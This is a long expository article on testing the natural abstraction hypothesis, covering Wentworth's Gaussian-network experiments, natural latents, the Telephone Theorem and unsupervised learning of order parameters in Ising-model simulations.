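# Testing whether learners recover known high-level variables in simulated worlds

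## The hypothesis and the idea of a world with a known answer

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world largely determines which abstractions are useful, so very different minds or machines that face the same world will end up with roughly the same ones. An abstraction here is a summary that drops most of the detail of a thing and keeps what helps to predict the rest of the world. For example, an engineer describes the gas in a cylinder by its pressure, temperature and volume and ignores the paths of the molecules.

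John Wentworth, an independent AI alignment researcher, set out the hypothesis and a plan for testing it in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (April 2021). He was motivated by the problem of getting machines to act on human values. People care about trees, cars and other people, and hardly at all about the quantum states underneath, so solving this problem requires translating between human concepts and whatever the machine uses internally. Shared concepts would make this translation far easier. The entry *Natural abstractions*, on a website that reviews AI safety research, estimates that one to ten full-time researchers work directly on the question.

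### Three claims and their experiments

Wentworth split the hypothesis into three claims: abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Abstractability means that, for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer numbers than the system itself can contain all the information about it that is relevant far away. Human-compatibility means that these summaries are the concepts people already use in everyday thought and speech. To test both, Wentworth proposed running a fairly detailed low-level simulation of something realistic and computing which information survives over a distance. Abstractability gains support if a handful of numbers carry that information, and human-compatibility also gains support if a person would recognise what those numbers describe. His first numerical results, on networks of random variables, could bear only on abstractability, because people have no everyday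 words for the parts of a random network.

Convergence means that a wide variety of learners come to use approximately the same summaries, where a learner is any procedure that builds a representation from data. The experiment is to train a predictor or an agent on a simulated environment whose abstractions the experimenter already knows, then look for those abstractions inside the trained system. Wentworth saw convergence as partly a mathematical question. He hoped for theorems about which learners pick up which abstractions in which environments, but he was not sure what the theorems should be and wanted experiments to suggest them. He eventually wanted to build an "abstraction thermometer", an instrument that would take any environment and return its abstractions in a standard format, and to use it on the real world as the final test.

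The plan moved slowly. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) wrote in *Natural Abstractions* that almost two years had passed since the announcement without a major empirical test. They thought other researchers were already making progress on the same question by studying the insides of neural networks.

### Balls in a box

Wentworth's example of a system that abstracts well is a set of balls bouncing in a closed box, and most of the vocabulary comes from it. Suppose there are 1,000 balls and every collision is perfectly elastic, so no motion turns into heat. The microstate is the full low-level description. It consists of three numbers for each ball's position and three for its velocity, 6,000 in all, plus the position of the walls. A macrovariable, such as the total energy or the number of balls in the left half of the box, is a quantity that one can compute from the microstate but that keeps only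 a little of its information.

Suppose somebody knows the microstate almost perfectly and wants to predict the box an hour from now. Suppose also that balls 5 cm across sit in a row, 50 cm apart, and the first is shot at the second with a tiny angular error. The first ball arrives off centre by about 50 cm times that angle (in radians). A struck ball leaves along the line joining the two centres at the moment of contact, so the second ball's angular error is roughly 50/5, or ten, times the original. Each further collision multiplies the error by about ten again, so an error of a millionth of a degree grows to tens of degrees in about eight collisions.

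Mathematicians call this exponential growth of small errors chaos. The motion is deterministic and reversible, so strictly speaking it destroys no information. But any real description has a limited number of decimal places, and every collision makes further, unrecorded digits matter.

Total energy does not have this problem. Collisions pass energy from ball to ball without changing the total, so a slightly wrong estimate of the total now is still only slightly wrong an hour later. The number of balls and the volume of the box also stay the same. Together, these three quantities determine the state of an ideal gas, so a physicist can work with gases without knowing anything about any particular molecule.

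Bouncing alone is not enough to make energy, number and volume the only quantities that persist. The simplest demonstration in *What is a Chaotic System?* (Fisch, 2009) is a single frictionless ball in a square box. The ball moves in only four directions, and its position at any later time is easy to predict. Someone who assumed that only those three quantities persist would have the wrong answers for that box.

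We can measure how much information persists using mutual information, written I(X; Y), which is the average reduction in uncertainty about one variable from learning another. It is measured in bits. Two fair coins that always land alike share one bit, and two unrelated coins share none. In the crowded box, a ball's position now shares practically no information with its position in an hour. The energy now and the energy in an hour, measured to some fixed precision, share as much as possible, since either value gives the other.

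What survives in this way is information at a distance, the part of a region's microstate that helps to predict regions far away in space or time. Wentworth had already built his account of abstraction on it in an earlier essay, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*. Write X for the microstate of a region and f(X) for a summary of it. The summary is good enough when

P(X_far | f(X)) = P(X_far | X),

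which means that the full microstate would not improve any prediction about the distant variables. The essay's examples are homely. An astronomer who predicts the path of the sun can treat other stars as points with a mass. A driver going from San Francisco to Los Angeles can plan the Los Angeles end of the trip knowing only the highway and the rough time of arrival.

In a 2022 podcast interview, AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth described nested shells around a region, where any influence has to cross one shell to reach the next. His main theorem at that point concerned the limit of ever more distant shells. Chan, Lang and Jenner object that interesting abstractions are found at intermediate distances. In their example, the rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but that detail is lost in another galaxy. An experimenter using a simulated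 world therefore has to choose a distance before there is a definite answer to look for.

### Natural latents

A latent variable is one that a model uses to explain the observations but that nobody observes directly. A coin's bias is an example, since we see only the flips. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) states two conditions that make a latent variable natural. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of a system and Λ the latent variable.

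The mediation condition requires that, for someone who knows Λ, neither part carries any further information about the other:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).

The redundancy condition requires that either part alone suffices to work out Λ:

H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0,

where H(Λ | X) is the uncertainty about Λ, in bits, that remains after one has seen X. Real cases meet both conditions only approximately, and the theory allows a small error in each.

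Temperature is the standard example of a natural latent. In a gas at equilibrium, either of two well-separated chunks gives a precise estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the motions in one chunk give almost no further information about the motions in the other. The chunks have to be large enough. A single roll of a die gives too little information to determine the die's bias, so the bias is not a natural latent over two single rolls, but it is approximately one over two batches of 500 rolls.

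The two conditions matter for convergence because of a theorem in the same paper. Suppose Alice and Bob make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, and each explains the link between the two parts with a latent that satisfies mediation. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice's latent is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Naturalness is sufficient because Bob's latent accounts for everything the two parts have in common, so it must already contain anything that each part reveals on its own. It is necessary because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since both trivially satisfy mediation. Alice's latent must then be computable from either part alone, which is the redundancy condition.

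This result does not show that trained systems converge, because it assumes that Bob has a mediating latent without showing that training gives a neural network one. It also concerns only what information the latent contains, not whether that information can feasibly be extracted. Chan, Lang and Jenner had raised this problem two years earlier with the example of a one-way function, whose output contains all the information about its input, although no feasible computation can recover the input from it. Two learners could therefore hold the same information and still be unintelligible to each other. Finding out whether ordinary training yields the variable in a readable form requires training learners and examining them.

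They also point out that the definitions depend on how one divides the system into variables. Their example is a pair of particles that always sit on the same side of the origin. The particles' two positions contain redundant information, but their centre of mass and separation do not, even though both descriptions are of the same physical situation.

### Planted and emergent variables

Abstractions found in a learner trained on real data are hard to check because nobody can list the true abstractions of the real world. If a network trained on photographs contains an internal variable that matches no human word, that variable might be a natural abstraction that people have missed, or it might be an accident of that network. A variable that matches the word "tree" is easier to interpret but still ambiguous, because people chose what to photograph. In a simulated world, the experimenter can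 check the learner against a ground-truth abstraction, meaning a macrovariable known before training starts. The experimenter can also change one rule of the world and run everything again.

Ground-truth abstractions come from two sources. One is the planted variable, which the builder writes into the program that generates the data. In the benchmark *BabyTheorist* (2026), for example, the learner sees pairs of coloured 15 × 15 grids, and a hidden program has turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. Each step of the program uses a selector to pick out some of the objects and performs a primitive operation on them. The experimenter can check any theory the learner forms against the program.

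An emergent variable follows from a program's rules without being written into the program. The Ising model, a textbook model of a magnet, is a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down and tend to match their neighbours. The program contains only this local rule, not the grid's average direction, called its magnetization. Yet when neighbours influence one another strongly enough, most of the grid lines up, and even distant patches share a direction. Energy in the box of balls is emergent in the same sense, because a programmer needs to write only positions, velocities and a collision rule.

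When the builder plants the variables, the correct answer is known with certainty and little work. Emergent variables must be derived, and the derivation can go wrong (as with the single ball in its square box), but they partly address the worry that the builder has merely put human concepts in and taken them out again.

### Learners and probes

These experiments mostly use three kinds of learner. Principal component analysis, the simplest, takes data with many correlated numbers and finds the few weighted sums of them that vary most across the data set. The other two are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic with many adjustable numbers. Training changes these numbers little by little to reduce the error of the output. An autoencoder passes its input through a layer of only a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them, so training makes those few numbers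 carry the information most useful for the reconstruction. A transformer, the design behind current language models, predicts the next item in a sequence from weighted mixtures of the earlier items, with weights that depend on the items themselves.

With principal component analysis, or an autoencoder whose narrow layer holds one or two numbers, an experimenter can plot those numbers against the known variable. A transformer produces thousands of intermediate numbers for each input, called activations, and no single one has to correspond to anything meaningful. Experimenters therefore usually train a probe, a small model that reads one chosen variable out of the activations. To test a transformer that predicts the box of balls, they could run it on several thousand new boxes, record the activations and each box's true energy, fit a weighted sum of the activations to the energy on half the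 boxes, and check its accuracy on the other half. Weighted sums are a sensible first try because researchers have repeatedly observed that high-level concepts often behave like approximately straight directions in the space of activations, which is the starting point of *How are linear representations learned?* (2026). It is harder to say how accurate a probe must be to show that the transformer recovered the variable, partly because a strong enough probe could compute the energy itself from activations that merely copy the input.

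### What success and failure would mean

Finding the energy in one network trained on one world shows that energy is learnable there, but this is weak support for convergence. For the hypothesis to hold, learners that differ in design and training objective must arrive at the same variable and avoid the many alternatives that would serve almost as well. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrate the second requirement with a gear that has a rotation speed and a temperature. A learner could track any weighted sum of the two, and varying the weights gives a continuous family of possible concepts. Wentworth instead expects a roughly discrete set that includes speed and temperature but not the mixtures. Simulated worlds are well suited to testing this prediction because the experimenter can check for the mixtures as easily as for the variables themselves.

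People disagree more about what would count as failure. The essay *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a small game in which an agent moves a cursor and flips pixels on a 6 × 6 black-and-white grid. One agent scores for black pixels in the top half and white ones in the bottom half. The other scores for a white rim and a black centre. Even if both had the same senses and memory limits, the first agent would probably form the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "middle". The essay objects that defenders can explain away any such divergence by pointing to a difference in senses, surroundings, constraints or goals, until the hypothesis covers only systems that are the same in every respect.

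Wentworth replied in the comments that he accepts only some of these excuses. He agrees that learners need mostly the same environment. He thinks different senses make convergence harder but don't prevent it, since people cannot see radio waves but still came to use the concept. But he wrote that a lack of convergence between systems with different goals or constraints would be one of the most canonical ways to falsify the hypothesis, provided that the goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. The pixel game rewards one narrow skill, so by this standard it is only weak evidence.

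That proviso is reasonable, but it could be used to dismiss almost any awkward result, because one can always say that a critic's system was too narrow or too weak. An advantage of a simulated world over a real one is that the experimenter can often calculate the best possible prediction from the data and check how close the learner comes to it. If a learner predicted nearly perfectly across many varied tasks but showed no trace of the ground-truth abstraction in any form that a fair test could detect, the result would be hard to dismiss on those grounds.

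A learner's failure to recover a known variable would not count against the hypothesis in two cases. Wentworth claims that natural abstractions let a system reason correctly with little computation, and he allows that a system with vast computing power could do without them and simulate every detail. In a very small world, simulating every detail also takes little computation. A network that has to predict ten balls one second ahead does best to track each ball, so the absence of a variable for energy would not be evidence against the hypothesis. The second case is a planted variable that has no detectable effect at a distance. A builder could plant the fact that a certain ball started in the top corner, but chaos would erase that information within seconds. A learner trained to predict the distant future ought to drop it, so scoring the omission as an error would penalize the behaviour that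 the hypothesis predicts.

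## A random Gaussian network: the first numerical tests, 2020 to 2022

Wentworth first worked out the idea of information at a distance on causal models small enough to solve by hand. A causal model is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly influences. One of these models, a medical sensor, dates from December 2019 according to *Natural Abstraction*, an index of essays on the subject, and Wentworth developed the approach in a series of essays during 2020. Suppose a sensor takes a hundred noisy readings of a patient's pulse and displays only their average. Two sets of readings with the same average produce the same display, so a nurse who sees only the display can ignore the separate readings. In so small a model, the right summary is clear without an experiment, but a numerical test becomes worth running when a system has so many variables that the summary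 is hard to guess.

### Fifty thousand variables in a plane

In *Computing Natural Abstractions* (April 2021), Wentworth reported such a test on a random network of 50,000 variables. For two distant regions X and Y, the general problem is to find which values of X lead to the same probabilities for Y. This is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any puzzle whose solutions are easy to check. Wentworth made it manageable by using only Gaussian variables, which follow the bell curve. Each variable was a weighted sum of its parents (the variables with arrows into it) plus independent noise, so standard matrix operations were enough. He suggested picturing a solid object whose molecules push on their neighbours while heat jostles them.

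He laid out the network using a Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points in a plane into a mesh of triangles. Most pairs of points in such a mesh are many steps apart, just as most pairs of places in physical space are far apart. He drew the weight on each arrow at random from a normal distribution with variance 2/3.

Wentworth's experiment involved no learner. He calculated the abstractions directly from a network he had written himself, so the experiment tests abstractability but not convergence.

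He picked three neighbourhoods of about 110 variables each. For neighbourhoods 1 and 2, and then for neighbourhoods 1 and 3, he calculated the matrix Cov[X, Y], which contains the covariance of every variable in one with every variable in the other. (Covariance measures how strongly two variables vary together, in the variables' own units.) For the first pair, with 109 and 129 variables, the matrix has about 14,000 entries. A singular value decomposition breaks it into separate patterns. Each pattern pairs a weighted sum of the variables in X with a weighted sum of those in Y, and its singular value is the covariance between the two sums. The number of singular values that are not zero is the rank of the matrix. These are the six largest for each of the two pairs:

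| Order | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 6.0 × 10⁵ | 7.5 × 10¹¹ |
| 2 | 1.2 × 10² | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10⁻¹ | 2.5 × 10⁸ |
| 4 | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.2 × 10³ |
| 5 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5 × 10¹ |
| 6 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.5 |

Standard computer arithmetic keeps about 16 digits, and Wentworth trusted only about eight of them after a decomposition like this. Anything below roughly a hundred-millionth of the largest value could therefore be rounding error, which leaves three singular values in each column. His more generous count was at most seven for the first pair and eight for the second. So about three numbers seemed to contain all the information that a patch of 110 variables had about a distant patch.

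Wentworth then compared the two summaries of neighbourhood 1, one calculated with neighbourhood 2 at the far end and the other with neighbourhood 3. The two leading weight patterns matched, with correlations of about 0.996. The next few also correlated strongly, and the rest looked like noise. Other runs of the script gave summaries of two, four or five dimensions, and the number that matched varied. The main failures came when the script happened to pick neighbourhoods that overlapped or were very close together.

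Wentworth tested whether the summary was just the variables on the patch's boundary. All influence on the outside has to pass through these variables, and they are the same whichever distant patch one picks. He fixed a centre and enlarged the neighbourhood around it. The number of boundary variables grew with the radius, but the size of the summary stayed flat.

The choice of graph made more difference. In an Erdős–Rényi graph, which joins pairs of points at random regardless of position, even the two most distant points are only a few steps apart. Such graphs abstracted better than Wentworth expected, but the summaries needed 10 or 12 variables and only sometimes matched across vantage points. When a reader asked whether the result would hold in three dimensions, Wentworth said he had not tried it but thought it should work at least as well as the random graphs.

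When the network's weights are low, noise wipes out all information over a distance, and when they are high, a single pattern dominates the whole network. Wentworth chose weights at the boundary between the two because he considered it the hardest case, and he argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere. That is plausible for this family of networks, but he published figures for only one setting of the weights.

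### What the cut-off can hide

The rank is the right thing to count. If we measure all variables from their averages, the best prediction of Y from X in a Gaussian system is

E[Y | X] = Cov[Y, X] · Cov[X]⁻¹ · X,

and the remaining uncertainty about Y is the same whatever value X takes. Everything that X reveals about Y therefore passes through this formula, and the rank of Cov[Y, X] is the number of separate quantities that it needs.

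The formula also contains Cov[X]⁻¹, which Wentworth left out when he read the summary's weights straight off the singular vectors. Suppose X consists of two thermometers. The first records the heat of an oven plus a random draught, the second records only the draught, and the distant Y depends only on the oven. The draught thermometer has zero covariance with Y, so the singular vector gives it no weight. But the best summary is the first reading minus the second, which removes the draught and leaves the oven's heat. The decomposition therefore gives the correct number of summary variables, one, but the wrong weights.

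The count of "about three" has a different weakness. It relies on singular values, which depend on the scale of the variables. In a mesh of triangles each point has about three parents on average, so with weights of variance 2/3 the expected variance roughly doubles at each step along the arrows. That probably explains singular values near a trillion in a network whose noise terms are all of the same modest size. A direction with variance 1 in both neighbourhoods 1 and 3 and a correlation of 0.9 between them would have a covariance of 0.9. This is about a trillionth of the largest singular value in that comparison, so the cut-off would discard the direction as rounding error, even though it would carry 1.2 bits of shared information. A direction with variance 10¹² in both neighbourhoods and a correlation of only 0.01 would have a covariance of 10¹⁰ and pass the cut-off easily, but it would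 carry less than a ten-thousandth of a bit.

Canonical correlation analysis avoids these problems. It first rescales each neighbourhood so that every direction within it has variance 1, and then decomposes the rescaled matrix

Cov[X]^(−1/2) · Cov[X, Y] · Cov[Y]^(−1/2).

Its singular values ρ₁, ρ₂, … are ordinary correlations between 0 and 1, and together they give the shared information in bits:

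I(X; Y) = −½ Σ log₂(1 − ρᵢ²).

An experimenter could then list how many bits each extra dimension adds, without deciding which numbers count as zero. A reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* had proposed a similar question, asking how much information at a distance each additional dimension gives, and expected diminishing returns but not necessarily a sharp bend. The variances in Wentworth's network differ so much that the rescaling would need more than the usual 16 digits of precision.

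The hidden directions may well be rare. A signal with a variance of about 1 is no bigger than the noise that enters at every node, so most such signals should become undetectable within a short distance. I expect the canonical correlations to show a few strong directions and many weak ones. The exact rank is still presumably well above three, because many separate paths connect two patches of a triangular mesh, and with random weights their contributions almost never cancel exactly. Wentworth's figures are better read as evidence that the singular values fall very quickly.

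Differences in scale also make the correlation of 0.996 harder to interpret. If a few combinations of variables in neighbourhood 1 vary enormously more than the others, an unscaled covariance will favour them whichever distant neighbourhood is used. One reader guessed that principal component analysis of the neighbourhood alone would give almost the same summary. Wentworth agreed that it roughly should if the neighbourhood is large enough to contain several parts far from each other, since information that travels across the neighbourhood is also likely to travel beyond it. Neither reported a comparison. The agreement between vantage points may therefore be real, but it is weaker evidence than a correlation of 0.996 suggests.

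Later theory for the Gaussian case does use canonical correlations. *Introduction*, the opening essay of a series on Gaussian natural latents, states that a Gaussian system with no exact ties between its parts has no exact natural latents, apart from trivial ones that are independent of the system. For a latent that is a function of the data, this is because every value of one part can occur with every value of the other, so any quantity that can be computed exactly from either part alone must be constant. For approximate natural latents, the essay previews a result that the best one covers the strongly correlated directions and leaves out the weak ones entirely. Correlations fall with distance, so a shared concept should lose its components one at a time as the observers move apart. This would be easy to check in Wentworth's network by moving the second neighbourhood away step by step.

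### Why linear approximation failed

Wentworth planned to extend the method to more realistic systems by treating each small region as approximately linear. About six months after the announcement, in a progress report on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he wrote that chaos had blocked this plan. He had hoped to calculate locally how fast nearby trajectories separate and deduce from this which information disappears, but the local rate is not enough to determine that.

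Two simple rules show why. One doubles a number at every step, and the other doubles it but keeps only the part after the decimal point, so that 0.7 becomes 0.4. Except at the point where the second rule wraps around, both have the same linear approximation, with a slope of 2, and both double any small error. Under plain doubling, the starting number can be recovered after 20 steps by dividing by 2²⁰. Under the second rule, an initial error of a millionth grows over 20 steps to about the whole range between 0 and 1, so a rough reading of the final number gives no usable information about the starting number. The difference comes entirely from the wrapping around, which does not occur within a small neighbourhood of a typical point. Wentworth made the same point with a trajectory that leaves a small box, travels around a large loop and returns close to where it started.

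The linear method still suits systems that have little noise and are not chaotic, which in practice usually means that most of their moving parts have friction. A box of bouncing balls and the weather do not meet these conditions.

Wentworth went back to theory and looked for tools that physicists already use to describe chaotic systems. One was the exponential family, a class of probability distributions, including the normal and the Poisson, that can be written in terms of a few chosen features of the data. He spent a couple of months generalising an old theorem that derives distributions of this form from low-dimensional summaries. A computer program would need far less memory to store a few features than a full distribution over every patch of wood in a chair. He was still unsure how to apply the generalised theorem. The other tool, the conserved quantity, led to a new theorem.

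### The Telephone Theorem

Wentworth published the theorem in *Information At A Distance Is Mediated By Deterministic Constraints* (2021) and named it after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … the layers that it passes through, where each layer depends on the earlier ones only through the layer just before it. The layers can be shells of air around a toaster or snapshots of a gas at successive times. Passing a message on cannot add information about the original, so

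I(M₀; M₁) ≥ I(M₀; M₂) ≥ I(M₀; M₃) ≥ … ≥ 0.

For finite variables, the amount of information never rises from one layer to the next and never drops below zero, so it must approach a limit. Far enough out, almost no information is lost between consecutive layers.

The rest of the theorem describes how information can survive such a step. Leon Lang, in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*, proved it for variables with finitely many values. Layers Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ contain equally much information about M₀ if and only if there are functions with

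fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁) with probability 1,

where each function keeps everything that its layer reveals about M₀. Wentworth calls such an equality a deterministic constraint. One can always take fₙ(Mₙ) to be the list of probabilities that a well-informed observer would assign to the possible original messages after seeing layer n.

A single bit can illustrate the theorem. If every player copies the bit exactly, the last player has the whole message however long the line is, and the constraint is that neighbouring players hold the same bit. If every player instead flips the bit with probability 0.1, the correlation between neighbours is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the correlation between the original and the nth copy is 0.8ⁿ.

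| Steps | Correlation with the original | Chance of matching it | Information in bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.80 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 66% | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 55% | 0.008 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 51% | 0.0001 |

After 20 steps, the observer assigns a probability of about one half to each original bit, whatever the last player says. The function fₙ is then practically constant, so it is almost identical in neighbouring layers, but only because it carries almost no information about the original bits.

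Wentworth's occasional summary of the theorem, that information is either perfectly conserved or completely lost, is true only of the later steps. If the first player flips the bit with probability 0.1 and everyone else copies exactly, 0.53 bits survive forever. The constraint also needs to be exact only in the limit. In his example, somebody cuts two pieces of string to match the length of a first, then two more to match each of those, and so on, with an independent error of standard deviation σ in each cut. No string exactly matches its parent, but the average length changes less and less between generations because the errors increasingly cancel out. In the limit, the average is as informative as one measurement of the original string with error σ.

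The theorem reduces the computation needed to test the hypothesis, because a program can solve equations to find quantities that stay equal from one layer to the next instead of calculating long-range probabilities. But the theorem doesn't limit the number of these quantities. A chain that perfectly copies an entire microstate satisfies it just as well as a gas that keeps only energy, particle number and volume. Wentworth had at times treated the theorem as an argument that summaries must be small, and he later agreed that this was too strong. The theorem therefore does not explain the small summaries in the Gaussian network, which are a separate empirical finding.

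### From theory back to numbers

In late 2021, Wentworth thought he was close to a program that would take in a low-level simulation and return its natural abstractions. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for this by mid-2022, but in the December 2022 update to *The Plan*, his yearly account of his research, he wrote that this "basically didn't happen". He and a collaborator, Jeffery Andrade, had tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple local rule, and had mostly failed. He also reported that a calculation of "local" abstractions in an image-generating network had worked quite well. He had not yet written up either experiment, so outsiders could not tell why the first had mostly failed or how he had judged the second a success.

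Informal records describe some checks from the summer of 2022 on networks trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Wentworth wanted to find small changes to the training images that would shift one network's weights in the directions to which its error was most sensitive, then test whether the same changes did this for a second network with a different design. One reader objected that two networks with zero training error already behave almost identically on the data, so a match might show little about their internal concepts. When Wentworth tried the approach on a simple classifier, the result depended mostly on a few digits that the network got wrong or only just right, and the effect he was looking for contributed very little.

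He then took a network that generates digits from a short list of input numbers, calculated how each pixel responds to small changes in those inputs, and applied a singular value decomposition to the responses. He found that features translated between networks much better this way, but the method revealed little about what went on inside them. He described the work as rough heuristic testing. These checks involved trained networks, but MNIST comes from real handwriting, with no list of true high-level variables to check a network against. The Gaussian network had a fully known microstate but no learner, so neither line of work was the convergence experiment Wentworth had proposed in 2021.

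### The criticism of 2023 and what followed

In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that major experiments were missing and questioned why theory had to come first. Evidence from trained networks was already available, but it was mixed. According to their summary in *Natural Abstractions*, different image networks often develop similar circuits, and researchers can often align the internal representations of separate networks. But on a task of combining elements of a mathematical group, networks with the same design and the same order of training data learned different representations.

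They also sketched an experiment that needed no further theory. An experimenter would train a model of the MNIST images, then search for the smallest summary of an image that makes its pixels independent of one another. If the hypothesis is right, the summary should contain roughly the digit and the style of handwriting. They warned that the calculation might be intractable and that the summary might be unreadable.

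Wentworth replied that he liked these ideas and had run similar checks the previous summer. He said he used experiments to find the right answers quickly, not to produce a defensible proof for other people. He also thought that the details he had not yet settled were the ones where an experimenter could easily measure the wrong thing. The history of the linear method partly supports this, since more runs of the Gaussian network would not have revealed the problem with chaos. But it does not excuse leaving the results unwritten. Other researchers could have learned from a detailed account of a failed attempt on the Game of Life whether the obstacle was computing power or the definition itself. In the same exchange, Wentworth accepted that the theory needed to cover finite distances and said this had turned out harder than he expected.

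His group spent 2023 and 2024 mostly on natural latents. The 2025 update to *The Plan* divides the remaining work into two parts. The "territory-first" part is to look for properties of physical systems that make certain summaries uniquely suitable. The "mind-first" part is to train networks with different designs on different data, work out how they represent the world, and look for convergence. The update calls the mind-first part wide open and less well understood than the other, and it reports no completed convergence experiment. It proposes training the networks on data from real physical systems, ideally images or video, for which the experimenter wouldn't know the correct high-level variables in advance.

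## Magnets: finding magnetization and phases from raw spins

Physicists began running experiments similar to Wentworth's convergence test in 2016, five years before he proposed it. They wanted software that could discover new phases of matter in simulation data, and they first tried it on magnets, whose phases they already knew. Most of this work uses the Ising model, the grid of tiny magnets that tend to match their neighbours.

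### The model and its answer key

Each site i of a square grid has a spin sᵢ, which is +1 (up) or −1 (down). The energy of the whole grid is

E = −J Σ sᵢsⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of neighbours and J, usually set to 1, is the strength of their influence. A matching pair lowers the energy by 1, and a mismatched pair raises it by 1. At temperature T, a grid with energy E turns up with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Low temperatures therefore strongly favour matching neighbours, while at high temperatures the spins look almost random. A Monte Carlo program draws samples by proposing one flip after another and accepting or rejecting each at random, in such a way that every grid appears with the right frequency in the long run.

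The magnetization m is the average of all the spins. For an infinite grid, the exact solution gives its size as

|m| = [1 − sinh⁻⁴(2/T)]^(1/8)

below the critical temperature, 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269, and zero above it. The drop is steep: |m| is 0.91 at T = 2.0, still 0.78 at T = 2.2, and zero from 2.269 upwards. Physicists call a macrovariable that distinguishes two phases in this way an order parameter. Magnetization is an emergent variable, and the exact solution supplies its answer key.

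### Principal components of 1,400 grids

In *Discovering Phase Transitions with Unsupervised Learning*, Wang (2016) generated 100 independent grids at each of 14 temperatures, from 1.6 to 2.9 in steps of 0.1. He wrote each grid as a row of N numbers, one per site, and ran principal component analysis on the 1,400 rows. The input did not include the temperatures, the energy formula or any indication of which sites were neighbours.

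Each component is a weighted sum of the spins, and its weights form a vector of length 1 at right angles to those of the other components. One component dominated, and its weights were nearly the same at every site, so the weighted sum was the magnetization up to a constant factor. When Wang plotted the grids by their first two components, they fell into three clusters, which separated more clearly on larger grids. Hot grids lay near zero and cold ones on either side, depending on whether most spins pointed up or down.

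Every spin is ±1 and averages zero over the data, so each has variance 1 and the total variance is N. The variance along the equal-weight direction is N times the average of m², so magnetization's share of the total is the average of m² over the data set. For Wang's 14 temperatures, the exact formula gives a share of about 42%, with the rest spread over hundreds or thousands of other directions.

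However, the grid's symmetry made magnetization much easier to find. The grid wraps around at its edges and all its sites are alike, so the covariance of two spins depends only on the displacement between them. The principal components of any such data are waves across the grid, and magnetization, which weights all spins equally, is the wave of infinite length. Hu, Singh and Scalettar (2017), in *Discovering Phases, Phase Transitions and Crossovers through Unsupervised Machine Learning*, saw this pattern in 400,000 Ising grids, where the second component resembled a sum of the longest waves that fit on the grid. Principal component analysis thus had to pick magnetization only from a list of waves that symmetry had fixed in advance, rather than from all conceivable macrovariables.

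### When the magnetization is always zero

In his second, harder experiment, Wang kept exactly half the spins up, which turns the model into a gas of particles that attract one another on a half-filled grid. Below the same critical temperature, the up spins gather into one band and the down spins into another, and the bands wrap around the grid either horizontally or vertically. The magnetization is zero in both phases, and Wang did not know beforehand which quantity would mark the transition.

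This time there were four leading components. Let L be the number of sites along one side, and give the site in column μ and row ν the angles θ = 2πμ/L and φ = 2πν/L. The four sets of weights were then cos θ, sin θ, cos φ and sin φ, each a wave that fits exactly once across the grid. Each orientation needs both a sine and a cosine because a band can form anywhere. In plots of one component against another, hot grids sat near the origin and cold ones surrounded them. The circular shapes prompted Wang to square the four components and add them, which removes the band's position and orientation. The result is proportional to

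S = (1/N²) Σ sᵢsⱼ [cos(θᵢ − θⱼ) + cos(φᵢ − φⱼ)],

summed over all pairs of sites. This is a structure factor, a measure of how strongly a pattern repeats at a given wavelength. It is large when the grid has separated into bands and falls as the bands melt.

Here a very simple learner helped Wang find a variable that he had neither planted nor looked for. But the learner supplied only the four waves, and Wang squared them himself. The squaring mattered because the four waves are equally strong, so principal component analysis can return any rotated mixture of them, and the components that Wang plotted were mixtures. Chan, Lang and Jenner illustrated this ambiguity with the speed and temperature of a gear. The sum of the four squares is the same for every such mixture, so two learners that returned different components would still give the same S.

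### Autoencoders and labelled phases

*Unsupervised learning of phase transitions* (Wetzel, 2017) compared four learners on 50,000 Ising grids of 28 × 28 spins, at temperatures from 0 to 5: ordinary principal component analysis, a nonlinear version of it, a plain autoencoder and a variational autoencoder. The variational autoencoder adds a training penalty that pushes the values in its narrow layer towards a bell curve, which discourages arbitrary encodings. Wetzel allowed each learner one latent variable and plotted it against the magnetization of every grid.

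The output of all four methods correlated clearly with the magnetization. The two principal component methods matched it most accurately, the variational autoencoder was slightly less accurate, with a nearly linear relationship, and the plain autoencoder was inaccurate. Wetzel expected this order because the principal component methods have fewer parameters to fit. He showed the results as scatter plots, without correlation coefficients. When he gave the variational autoencoder a second latent variable, the second variable stayed very close to zero.

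The variational autoencoder also learned less obvious order parameters. If J is negative, neighbouring spins tend to point in opposite directions, and the cold grid forms a checkerboard. Its order parameter is the staggered magnetization, an average that counts every second spin with its sign reversed, and the latent variable tracked it closely. For a three-dimensional magnet whose spins are arrows that can point anywhere in a plane, the autoencoder needed two latent variables, and the length of the vector they form tracked the length of the average arrow. *Supervised and Unsupervised Deep Learning Applied to the Majority Vote Model* (2025) extended the method to a system with no thermal equilibrium, in which each site usually adopts the majority opinion of its neighbours. It reports that a variational autoencoder's latent variable and its reconstruction error both mark the transition in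 this system.

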